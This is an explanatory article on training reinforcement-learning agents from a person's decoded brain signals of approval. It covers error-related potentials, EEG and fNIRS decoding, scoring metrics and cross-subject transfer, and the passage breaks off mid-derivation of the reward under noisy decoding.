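# Training a reinforcement-learning agent from a person's brain signals of approval and disapproval

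## What does it mean to train an agent from a brain signal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the score. Since about 2010, a small group of researchers in robotics and brain-computer interfaces has been testing brain signals as another source. A person watches the agent while a scanner records their brain activity. A statistical model, called the decoder, estimates from each recording whether the person approved of what the agent had just done. The agent learns from that estimate, either instead of the programmed score or alongside it.

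The trainer is the person whose brain supplies the feedback. The intended reward is a scoring rule that captures exactly what the trainer wants the agent to achieve. Brain feedback is appealing partly because, for many tasks, nobody can write this rule down, but people can often recognise a bad move at once.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to reach for one of several cups on a table, and only the trainer knows which one. The trainer sits nearby wearing a cap of electrodes. The arm starts by moving at random, and its first move takes the hand a few centimetres to the left, away from the correct cup.

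The trainer sees this happen while the electrodes record continuously, and the software cuts out the stretch of signal that begins with the movement. If the trainer noticed a mistake, that stretch will probably contain an error-related potential, an electrical response that occurs within about a second of noticing an error. The decoder takes the stretch and returns a number, such as a probability of 0.8 that the trainer saw an error. It can do this because the researchers have already fitted it to labelled recordings from the same trainer, a step called calibration.

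The decoder's probability then has to be converted into a reward. In the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) review in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, the most common rule gives the agent −1 when the decoder detects an error and +1 when it does not. The method in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) keeps more of the information by converting the probability itself into a number and adding that to the task's own reward. The plus-or-minus rule counts the lack of an error response as approval. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, liken this to the presumption of innocence and note that the lack of a response could just as well be treated as no feedback.

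Last, the agent lowers its estimate of how well things go when it moves left from that position, which makes the same move a little less likely next time. Then it moves again. The agent never receives the cup's location. It has to learn how to reach the cup from wherever the hand is, using a long series of unreliable judgments about single moves.

The doctoral thesis *Robot learning and control using error-related cognitive brain signals* (Iturrate Gil, 2014) describes a real experiment close to this one. Twelve volunteers watched a cursor on a screen, then a simulated robot arm, then a real one. The simulated arm could move its hand left, right, up or down among 13 positions, and it made one move every 2.5 to 4 seconds. A run lasted 100 moves, so a volunteer judged the arm for about four to seven minutes at a time.

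### The terms of reinforcement learning

The state is whatever the agent's choice depends on, such as the position of the hand. An action is one of the moves available to the agent in that state. The reward, $R_{t+1}$, is the number the agent receives after the action it takes at time $t$. The policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

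An agent that cared only about the next reward would do badly at most tasks, so the quantity it tries to maximise is the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward less weight the later it comes. When $\gamma$ is near 0, mainly the immediate reward matters, and when it is near 1, a reward many steps away counts almost as much as one now.

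The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The value of an action, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent takes that action first and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,]$$

The advantage is the difference between the two, that is, how much better the action is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state:

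$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 for grasping the cup and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From its current position, it can grasp the cup on the third move by a direct route or on the fifth by a detour around a bottle. The Q-value of starting on the direct route is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the Q-value of starting on the detour is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. If the current policy picks each route half the time, the value of the position is the average of the two Q-values, about 0.733. The direct route therefore has an advantage of about +0.077, and the detour has an advantage of about −0.077.

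In this example, neither first move earns an immediate reward, but a trainer who is watching would probably object to the detour. This suggests that a trainer's reaction may sometimes be closer to an advantage than to a reward.

The example also shows why an agent might need help. If the arm is rewarded only for a successful grasp, it may move at random for a very long time without earning any reward. When it finally earns one, it has no direct indication of which earlier moves helped. Researchers call such a reward sparse, as opposed to a dense reward, which scores every step or nearly every step.

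### Explicit and implicit feedback

People have helped reinforcement-learning agents in several ways without brain scanners. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes demonstrations, where a person performs the task for the agent to copy, from evaluative feedback, where the person only watches and judges. It compares the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

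In the simplest form of evaluative feedback, the trainer presses one key for good and another for bad, and the software credits each press to what the agent was doing a moment earlier. One method that Poole and Lee describe allows for a human delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A trainer can also give ratings on a scale or compare clips. In the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, which Poole and Lee also describe, the trainer sees two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A model then assigns a reward to every step of both clips, and the researchers adjust the model until the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. The agent trains on the model's rewards, so the trainer does not have to watch everything the agent does, but some Atari games still took around 5,500 comparisons. ChatGPT's training also used human feedback of this general sort.

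All of this feedback is explicit, meaning that the trainer gives it deliberately to inform the agent. Implicit feedback comes from reactions that the trainer does not deliberately produce, such as a frown or a brain response. Poole and Lee use "implicit" only for visible social cues and call biological signals "intrinsic", but more recent work on brain feedback tends to call both "implicit".

One reason to use an implicit channel is to spare the trainer effort. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) object that giving a robot continuous explicit feedback is very demanding and tiresome. A brain response occurs automatically while the trainer watches, but watching still takes effort. Iturrate Gil asked the volunteers to assess every movement as correct or incorrect and to save their blinks for set rest periods. A trainer who has stopped paying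 attention to the arm cannot be relied on to notice its mistakes.

Researchers also hope that brain signals can give the agent feedback at every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) presents decoded brain responses as a way to turn a sparse reward into a dense one without anyone having to design the reward or label the data by hand. A person can also demonstrate the task while their brain responses mark which parts of the demonstration went wrong, which would be difficult with buttons. Poole and Lee considered the evidence inconclusive on whether brain feedback arrives faster and more consistently than button presses.

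The third reason is access. A person with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or in a locked-in state, may be unable to press a key or speak, but could in principle still train a device by watching it. There is very little direct evidence for this so far. Among the reinforcement-learning experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tabulate, only one participant had a spinal cord injury, and all the others were healthy. The decoder was right about 64% of the time for that participant and about 69% for the healthy person in the same study.

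### Judging is different from steering

In most brain-computer interfaces that move a robot or a wheelchair, the user produces a mental command, the decoder translates it into a direction, a speed or a target, and the device carries it out. Iturrate Gil calls this the control paradigm and contrasts it with a teaching paradigm, in which the device chooses its own moves and the user only assesses them.

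Steering an arm takes more information per move than teaching it. If the arm has four possible moves, a user who steers it has to pick out one of the four each time, for as long as the arm is in use. A user who teaches it only has to give a yes or no for each move, and can in principle stop once the arm has a good policy. Teaching takes longer to get the arm to the cup, because the arm has to make mistakes first. Under direct control it can get there on the first attempt if the decoder reads the command correctly. Iturrate Gil warns that the learning time grows exponentially with the size of the task.

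A device can also use error responses to correct a mistake without learning from it. Some spelling programs for paralysed users cancel the last letter when the decoder detects an error, and some robots undo their last movement. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues distinguish such correction from learning, since a device that only undoes a mistake is just as likely to make it again.

### Three ways to record the brain

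Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and estimates blood oxygen near the brain's surface from the light that returns. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood oxygen, but it covers the whole brain and requires the person to lie inside a large magnet. Both blood-based methods are slow because fresh blood takes seconds to arrive after brain cells become active.

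| Scanner | Timing | Spatial detail | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Over 1,000 readings a second, with almost no lag | About 5–9 cm | Wearable cap; movement, muscle activity and sweat disturb the signal |
| fNIRS | 2–10 readings a second; the response lags by 5–7 seconds | About 1 cm, with poor sensitivity deeper than 1.5–2 cm under the skull | Wearable headband; the trainer can sit, stand or walk |
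| fMRI | About one reading every 2 seconds; the response lags by up to 8 seconds | Below 1 mm at best, including deep areas | None; the trainer lies in a large, noisy machine |

The EEG figures come from *New Directions in Exercise Prescription*. For fNIRS, the spatial resolution comes from *Hyperscanning*, the reading rate and depth limit from *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, and the lag from *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025). For fMRI, the timing comes from *A conceptual space for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* and the spatial detail from *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures*. *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* is the source for what a person can do while wearing an fNIRS device or lying in an fMRI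 scanner.

For training an agent, the lag matters more than the reading rate. If an arm moves every 2.5 to 4 seconds, the fNIRS response to one move arrives after the arm has made one or two more, and the software has to work out which move the trainer disliked. EEG mostly avoids this problem, which helps explain why most of the experiments use it even though it shows only roughly where in the brain a signal arose.

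### A short history

In 2010, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez applied the idea to robots in *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*, in which two people watched a virtual robot reach for one of five positions and their EEG supplied the reward. Others had already used error responses in a similar way. In another paper, the three credited predecessors with a simple learning task of the same kind, and Chavarriaga and colleagues had computed, after the fact, how three people's error responses could have corrected the choices of a moving cursor. Iturrate Gil's thesis later used a real robot arm, and in 2017 Kim and colleagues had people direct a robot with hand gestures, whose meanings it learned from their error responses. By 2021 there was enough work for Poole and Lee to review it as a field. *Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms* (2025) introduced the name "Reinforcement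 Learning via Brain Feedback" for a system that tuned the contrast and frequency of visual stimuli, using real-time fMRI as the reward. It measured the brain's response to the stimuli, which is quite different from a trainer's approval. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) used the name "reinforcement learning from neural feedback", deliberately echoing the "reinforcement learning from human feedback" used on chatbots. They recorded 25 people with fNIRS as they watched or guided agents in three simulated tasks. They had not yet trained an agent on those signals, but tested the preceding step, whether a decoder could estimate from the recordings how well the agent was doing.

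## How does a brain recording become a like or a dislike?

A decoder can tell approval from disapproval only if the two differ in the recording. With EEG, researchers look for the error-related potential, a well-mapped sequence of peaks that psychologists had studied for nearly two decades before anyone used it to train a robot. fNIRS has no similarly well-mapped signal, so the decoder has to find whatever patterns it can in slow changes in blood oxygen.

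### The response to an error

When a person presses the wrong button in a fast reaction test, the voltage near the top of the head dips. This dip, called the error-related negativity (ERN), begins at about the moment the hand muscles become active and peaks roughly 80 milliseconds later, according to *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002). A positive peak usually follows, between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the press and somewhat further back on the scalp. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues note that this second peak does not follow every error and seems to depend on the person being aware of the mistake. People who build brain-computer interfaces call the whole sequence an "error-related potential".

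The dip can occur without a faulty movement. In an experiment that Holroyd and Coles describe, participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed and then saw whether their estimate was close enough. Feedback that it was not close enough produced a similar dip about 250 milliseconds after appearing on the screen.

The dip also comes later in someone watching another person make the mistake than in the person who makes it. Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating robotic actions*, put its peak at 250 to 270 milliseconds. A delay is expected because an observer has to see the action before judging it. A positive peak sometimes follows at 350 to 450 milliseconds, and another negative peak often follows between 400 and 550. The positive peak tends to be missing when the error has no consequences for the observer, according to Lingelbach and colleagues, and a volunteer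 watching a cursor on a laboratory screen has very little at stake.

Even these timings are only a rough guide. People who watched a cursor move the wrong way showed a positive peak at 200 milliseconds, a negative one at 260 and another positive one at 330, while people who watched a robot arm showed a positive peak at 300 and a negative one at 400. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to work out which peaks to expect from each type of error, but concluded that the published results are too inconsistent to tell.

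The response is also small. In *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, the dip averaged −2.63 microvolts when participants watched an error and −2.07 when they watched a correct response. The difference was statistically significant only when half of the observed responses were errors, and even then only barely. Ongoing EEG activity is typically tens of microvolts. Psychologists average many trials because activity unrelated to the event tends to cancel out, and averaging a hundred trials reduces it about tenfold. A decoder can't do this when judging a robot's latest move, because it has only one trial to use.

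It would help the agent if worse mistakes produced bigger brain responses, and there is some evidence that they do. In a test with four buttons, two for each hand, the ERN was largest when participants used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger. But *Slip or fallacy?* suggests that the brain runs two separate yes-or-no checks, one for the hand and one for the finger, and that the two responses add up. If so, the experiment does not show that the brain measures how bad an error is.

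### The dopamine theory

Holroyd and Coles proposed that the ERN reflects the brain's own reinforcement-learning signal. They started from recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys' midbrains. Before a monkey has learned to press a lever when a green light comes on, these cells fire in a burst when it receives a reward. Once it has learned the task, they fire in a burst at the light and no longer do so at the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, the cells fire less at the moment it was due. The cells therefore seem to respond to events that turn out better or worse than predicted, and not to the pleasure of the reward.

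Reinforcement-learning algorithms compute a very similar quantity, the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The error compares what the agent expected at time $t$ with the reward it then received plus what it expects now. For the robot arm that could reach the cup directly or by a detour, the starting position had a value of 0.733. The first step of the detour earns no reward and leads to a position worth 0.729, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.733 \approx -0.077$. The negative sign means that the step left the arm worse off than expected.

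In the theory, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, compute this error. When the error is negative, the midbrain cells release less dopamine. Dopamine normally restrains certain neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. With less dopamine, these neurons become more active, and electrodes on the scalp record this activity as the ERN. The anterior cingulate cortex selects which of several competing brain systems controls movement, and it uses the error signal to learn which of them should have control.

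To test the theory, Holroyd and Coles had participants learn by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each of six stimuli. Each press won or lost them one cent, and the stimuli changed after every 300 trials. If the ERN marks the first moment when things look worse than expected, it should follow the feedback while participants are still guessing, and follow the button press once they know the right answer and can tell they have made a mistake. A computer model built on the theory accounted for much of the results.

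The theory appeals to anyone who wants to train an agent from EEG because it suggests that the trainer's brain already computes the kind of number the agent needs. Later evidence has been less favorable. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* describes the evidence for a link to dopamine as mixed. It also reports that many researchers now interpret the response to feedback as a positive response to reward that is absent after bad news, rather than a negative response to the bad news. *Slip or fallacy?* also points out that the theory treats the anterior cingulate cortex as a controller of movement, which implies that an ERN should occur only when people act themselves. Yet watching someone else's error seems to involve similar brain areas. The theory as Holroyd and Coles first stated it therefore does not cover a trainer who sits still and watches a robot.

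A decoder can work even if none of this is settled, as long as recordings after good and bad actions differ. But a working decoder doesn't show whether that difference reflects disapproval or only surprise.

### The slower response in the blood

When a patch of the brain becomes active, extra blood usually brings it more oxygen than its cells need, so oxygen-carrying haemoglobin rises there and oxygen-depleted haemoglobin falls. The two absorb near-infrared light differently, so an fNIRS device with two wavelengths can estimate both. Santaniello and colleagues at Tufts University used 690 and 830 nanometres, with sensors over the left and right prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. They chose this region partly because earlier research had linked it to reward-based decisions, both in people playing a video game and in people watching one.

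The blood response that fNIRS measures lags behind brain activity by several seconds, so a reading is better for judging a stretch of play than for judging a single action.

### From recording to probability

A surgical-robot experiment by Lingelbach and colleagues shows how the processing works for EEG. Sixteen volunteers with no surgical experience watched 1,000 clips, each 1.5 seconds long, in which a robot arm pressed a rod against model organs. They silently judged each attempt as good or bad. Small lights marked the target tissue and went out if the robot pressed in the right place and hard enough. Sixty-four electrodes recorded 1,000 readings a second.

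The software filtered the signal to keep only oscillations between 0.2 and 10 times a second. This removes slow drift, which can come from sweat or a loosening electrode, and much of the faster activity from muscles and electrical equipment. Blinks and heartbeats pass through this filter, so a second program separated the recording into components and removed those that seemed to come from the eyes, heart or muscles.

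The software then cut a window for each clip, from 0.2 seconds before it started to 2 seconds after. It subtracted the average signal in the first 0.2 seconds from the rest of the window, so every window began at about zero. It is harder to say when an action begins with a smoothly moving arm than with a cursor that jumps from square to square, and Lingelbach and colleagues warn that observers may differ over when a movement starts to look wrong.

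The classifier's input is a set of numbers called features. The simplest features are the voltages themselves, but even after the researchers reduced the recording to 100 readings a second, the last 0.65 seconds of a window contained 4,160 of them (64 electrodes × 65 readings). Each volunteer saw only 350 bad clips, and the researchers used an equal number of good ones, which gave at most 700 examples. With so few examples and so many numbers, a classifier will easily find patterns that are there by accident. The researchers therefore used a method called xDAWN, which combines the signals from the 64 electrodes into a few weighted mixtures in which the response to the event stands out most clearly from the background.

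**Classifying.** Linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, remains a common choice. It takes the average feature values of the error trials, $\mu_e$, and of the correct trials, $\mu_c$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together from trial to trial. For a new recording $x$ it computes a weighted sum:

$$z = w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_e - \mu_c), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top(\mu_e + \mu_c) + \ln\frac{\pi_e}{\pi_c}$$

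A feature gets a large weight if it differs a lot between the two groups and varies little within them. Before it processes the recording, the decoder assumes that a share $\pi_e$ of actions are wrong and a share $\pi_c$ are right. With few trials, the estimate of $\Sigma$ is unreliable, so programmers usually pull it towards a simpler matrix, a correction called shrinkage.

Methods from Riemannian geometry change the features and leave the classifier alone. They describe each window by its covariance matrix, which records how strongly each signal varies and how closely it moves with every other signal. (A plain covariance matrix ignores the order of events within the window, so for error responses programmers usually append the average response to each trial first.) Ordinary distances between such matrices are misleading. If there were only one electrode, the matrix would be a single number,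 the variance, and a rise from 1 to 2 would count for half as much as a rise from 2 to 4, although both are doublings. Riemannian geometry treats the two as equal, which makes the decoder less sensitive to the overall strength of a recording. In practice the software compares each matrix $C_i$ with an average matrix $\bar{C}$,

$$S_i = \log\left(\bar{C}^{-1/2}\, C_i\, \bar{C}^{-1/2}\right)$$

and passes the entries of $S_i$ to an ordinary classifier. Lingelbach and colleagues passed them to linear discriminant analysis.

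A neural network can learn its own features. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* (Ren, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that receives one second of signal from just two electrodes at the top of the head, with 64 readings from each. One branch detects patterns across the electrodes, another detects patterns over time, and a final layer combines them.

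**Outputting a probability.** Linear discriminant analysis converts the weighted sum $z$ into a probability that the action was an error, using the formula $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A neural network's final layer does much the same with a function called softmax, which produces one probability for each class. To get a yes or no, the software labels the action an error if its error probability is above some threshold.

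### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need examples with known answers, which researchers usually get by programming mistakes into the task. In *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024) analysed recordings of people who steered a snake around a screen with two keys. On 20% of key presses, the program turned the snake the wrong way. It labelled those presses as errors and all others as correct, without asking the player.

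This kind of label records what the program did. It reflects the player's judgement only if the player noticed the wrong turn and minded it, which may not be true in every trial or task. Lingelbach and colleagues partly checked this by having nine other people rate the clips beforehand, and their ratings mostly agreed with the official labels.

Calibration is slow because mistakes have to be fairly rare to stand out. At an error rate of 20%, it takes 1,000 actions to collect 200 errors. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues say a calibration session usually lasts 20 to 30 minutes and warn that people may find it monotonous and tiring.

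### How to score a decoder

Accuracy, the share of all actions that the decoder labels correctly, is a poor measure of performance when errors are rare. Ren and colleagues tested their network on a public dataset in which six people watched a moving cursor. Of the 6,437 trials, 5,115 were correct moves, so a decoder that labeled every move "correct" without using the brain signals would be 79.5% accurate. The paper reports slightly lower accuracies, about 78%, for transfer between tasks.

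Other measures count the two kinds of mistake separately. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the decoder detects, and specificity is the share of correct actions that it labels correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so the decoder that labels every action correct gets 50%. When Ren and colleagues tested the network on people it had not seen in training, its sensitivity in the first session was 57% and its specificity was 78%. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 67%, although its plain accuracy was 73%.

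The area under the curve, or AUC, measures a decoder's performance without having to choose a threshold. It is the probability that the decoder gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct action. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The surgical-robot decoder reached 0.67 when it used the last 0.65 seconds of the window, and about 0.6 or a little less when it used earlier portions. This fits the idea that people watching a complicated action take longer to judge it. But the lights on the tissue looked different in good and bad clips, and Lingelbach and colleagues concede that the decoder may have picked up some of the brain's response to the lights.

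Precision is the share of detected errors that are real. The F1 score combines precision with sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

It is high only when both are high. With three or more classes, researchers usually compute an F1 score for each and average them.

Even a fairly good decoder can have low precision. Suppose a decoder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the agent gets one action in five wrong. Out of 100 actions, 20 are wrong, and the decoder catches 16 of them. The other 80 are right, but the decoder flags 20% of those too, another 16. Only 16 of the 32 errors it reports are real, so its precision is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but its F1 score for errors is only 0.62.

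The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because there are fewer real errors left to catch and more correct actions to flag by mistake:

| Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions per 1,000 | Real errors detected | False alarms | Detected errors that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 1 in 5 | 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
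| 1 in 100 | 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The decoder is far more reliable when it reports no error than when it reports one. If one action in five is wrong, it reports no error for 68 of every 100 actions, and 64 of those 68 are right. For nine in ten of its reported errors to be real at the same error rate and sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 80% to almost 98%.

The decoder's probabilities also need correcting if errors are more or less common in use than in training. Researchers often train on equal numbers of right and wrong actions, which amounts to setting $\pi_e = \pi_c$ in the formula above. Suppose such a decoder gives a probability of 0.8 that the robot arm's latest move was wrong. That is odds of four to one, assuming half of all moves are wrong. If only one move in five is wrong, the prior odds are one to four, and multiplying the two gives even odds, or a probability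 of 0.5. An agent that uses the uncorrected 0.8 will give up on good moves too quickly.

Some experiments report much better decoders. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* reports an average sensitivity of 96%, specificity of 99% and precision of 97% for eight people who felt the errors through touch. In the main version of that experiment, participants also had to move when they recognised an error. Brain activity from preparing that movement might have made the errors easier to decode, so the researchers recorded further sessions without the movement to investigate this. A trainer who only watches a screen is unlikely to get figures this high.

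### The Tufts fNIRS dataset

Santaniello and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether fNIRS can do the same job. They presented it at AAAI 2026 and released the recordings.

The 25 participants were 19 to 27 years old. The researchers excluded two from the analysis because of technical problems or because they did not consent to the release of their recordings. The three tasks were picking up a block with a robot arm and placing it on a mark, landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander), and flying a bird through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). Participants either watched an agent perform the task (the passive condition) or performed it themselves with a keyboard or game controller (the active condition). Each person completed three or four of the six combinations of task and condition, for 2 to 5 minutes each, so every combination has at least ten participants.

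In the passive condition, the agent's failures were scripted. It began each attempt with a nearly optimal policy, then, with a probability of about 0.3, switched to a bad one until the attempt ended. The researchers call the moment of the switch the point of failure. In Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, the program made the agent fail by moving all the probability of its best action to its least likely one. The robot arm either moved smoothly to the wrong place, in a "suboptimal" attempt, or jerked its joints at random, in a "worst-case" attempt, which could make it drop or throw the block.

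The researchers labelled every moment before the point of failure "optimal" and every moment after it "suboptimal". When the decoder had to distinguish three classes, they labelled each moment after failure either "suboptimal" or "worst-case". To measure how bad an action was on a continuous scale, they compared it with what ten near-optimal policies would have done in the same state and averaged the disagreement. Using ten policies makes a good but unusual route less likely to count as a mistake.

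The software cut the blood-oxygen signal into windows, usually 5 to 7 seconds long, with a new one starting every 1 or 2 seconds. Each window took the label of its last moment. The software summarised each of eight signals by its mean, slope, intercept, standard deviation and two measures of the shape of its distribution, which gave 48 features. The researchers then trained several standard classifiers, including a small neural network. In an earlier paper on the same project, they had found that keeping only the mean, the standard deviation and one shape measure raised one network's F1 score from 72% to 86%.

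They tested the decoders in several ways. A decoder trained and tested on the same person had an F1 score of 0.79 for two classes and 0.75 for three. A "pooled" decoder, trained on a group and tested on other recordings from the same group, averaged 67% for two classes and 46% for three. Random guessing would give about 50% and 33%. The hardest test was on people the decoder had never encountered, and there it did no better than guessing. The researchers then gave it 20% of the new person's data and tested it on the rest, a procedure called fine-tuning. The F1 scores of the neural network were as follows:

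| Task | Two classes: pooled | New person | Fine-tuned | Three classes: pooled | New person | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
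| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Santaniello and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved the scores by 17% for two classes and 41% for three. These are relative gains from very low starting scores. The average two-class score in the table rises from 0.49 to 0.55, which is closer to a 13% gain and leaves the decoder only slightly better than chance. The average three-class score rises from 0.29 to 0.41.

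The scores for familiar people may also be too high. Two six-second windows that start one second apart share five seconds of signal. If the researchers divided the windows at random into training and test data, the decoder could score well partly by recognising signal that was also in its training data. The fine-tuned decoders could have benefited in the same way, since their extra training data came from the person they were tested on. Scores on entirely new people don't have this problem, and those scores are at chance.

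The continuous measure shows the same gap between familiar and new people. For familiar people, the decoders' predictions accounted for 77% of the variation in the agent's errors when participants watched and 81% when they played. For new people playing Lunar Lander, the predictions accounted for only 1%, rising to 23% after fine-tuning with 30% of their data. Even after fine-tuning, the predictions for new people were not usable in any other condition. Some participants called watching the agents boring, and Santaniello and colleagues suspect that this weakened the signal in the passive conditions, which matter most if a trainer is only supposed to watch.

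### Moving a decoder between people and tasks

EEG decoders also lose accuracy on new people, though usually not all of it. People's brains fold differently, their skulls vary in thickness, electrodes never sit in quite the same place, and one person's response may come later than another's. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of neural-network methods, still calls the problem a fundamental challenge.

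Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues collect most of the figures for error responses. In a study by Schönleitner and colleagues with 12 participants, decoders fitted to each person had a balanced accuracy of 88.3%. A generic decoder, trained on the other participants, had 72.7%. Adapting it with labelled trials from the new person raised this to 84.3%, but a generic decoder is meant to avoid the need to collect such trials. The researchers also let the decoder adapt without labels, by treating its own guesses as correct. This lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 68.5% on average, although it could help people for whom the generic decoder already worked well.

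Lopes-Dias and colleagues found no significant difference between personal and generic decoders among 15 people. The generic decoder caught 72.6% of errors and the personal ones caught 70.0%, and both had a specificity of about 87%. People whose personal decoders worked poorly tended to do better with the generic one, probably because it was trained on more data, but some people with good personal decoders did worse with it.

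Simulation is another way to get more data. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues generated artificial EEG for 15 imaginary people, with 1,200 trials each, and randomly varied the timing, size and location of the peaks. A decoder trained only on this data reached balanced accuracies between 62.7% and 72.9% on four test sets, some simulated and some recorded from real people. Without any calibration, it did roughly as well as a generic decoder trained on real people.

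A decoder can also fail when the same person moves to a new task. Iturrate and colleagues found that the timing of error responses varied between tasks, so a decoder trained on one task checked for the peaks at the wrong time in another. After they corrected for the shift, the transferred decoder was right about 81% of the time. The type of error seems to matter less than one might expect. Kim and Kirchner trained decoders on people watching errors and tested them on the same people when a system misread their commands. The balanced accuracy was 79%, compared with 75% for decoders trained on other people's responses to misread commands. Still, half of the eight participants would have been better off with a decoder trained on misread commands.

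The most encouraging result comes from *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, in which Agarwal, Xu and colleagues recorded five people as they watched an agent play three simple grid games. When decoders were trained and tested on the same game, the AUC was 0.89 for Maze, 0.83 for Catch and 0.77 for Wobble. A decoder trained on Catch and applied to Maze without any changes reached 0.91, so it did about as well as one trained on Maze. But the games were very alike. In all of them the agent made one discrete move every 1.5 seconds, which leaves little room for the timing differences that had caused problems for Iturrate and colleagues.

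Ren and colleagues tried a bigger transfer, from spelling programs to a moving cursor. They first trained their network on the brain responses of people seeing which letter a spelling program had picked, then fine-tuned it on one person watching the cursor and tested it on the others. They repeated this with a second spelling program. The preliminary training raised average accuracy from 75.8% to 78.5% with the first speller and 77.5% with the second. When the fine-tuning data came from one particular participant, however, training on the second speller lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 66.5%.

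## How does the agent learn from feedback that is often wrong?

Even with a familiar trainer, a decoder often mislabels between a fifth and a third of the trainer's signals. An agent can still learn from these labels if it averages many of them. How well this works depends on whether the errors cancel out over time and on where the learning algorithm uses the labels.

### The signal as the whole reward

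The simplest option is to throw away the task's own reward and use the decoded judgement, $h$, in its place. Suppose $h$ is −1 when the decoder flags an error and 0 when it does not. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value for every action in every state, the update after each move is then

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\,h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

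where $s'$ is the state the move leads to and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and $\eta = 0.1$, one flag lowers the value of the arm's leftward move to −0.1, and the agent will prefer any move that has not yet attracted a flag. With $\gamma = 0$ the stored value is simply a running average of the labels for that move. With a higher $\gamma$ the agent also avoids moves that lead to positions where it expects more flags. A related method, COACH, treats the reaction as an advantage instead of a reward.

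This option suits tasks for which nobody can write a reward function, but it leaves the agent with no other information to correct a bad decoder's mistakes.

### What decoding errors do to the reward

Suppose the decoder flags a wrong action with probability $p$ and a right one with probability $q$. In the terms used for scoring decoders, $p$ is the sensitivity and $q$ is one minus the specificity. Each flag costs the agent one point. If $w$ is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, then

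$$\mathbb{E}[\text{penalty}] = q + (p - q)\,w$$

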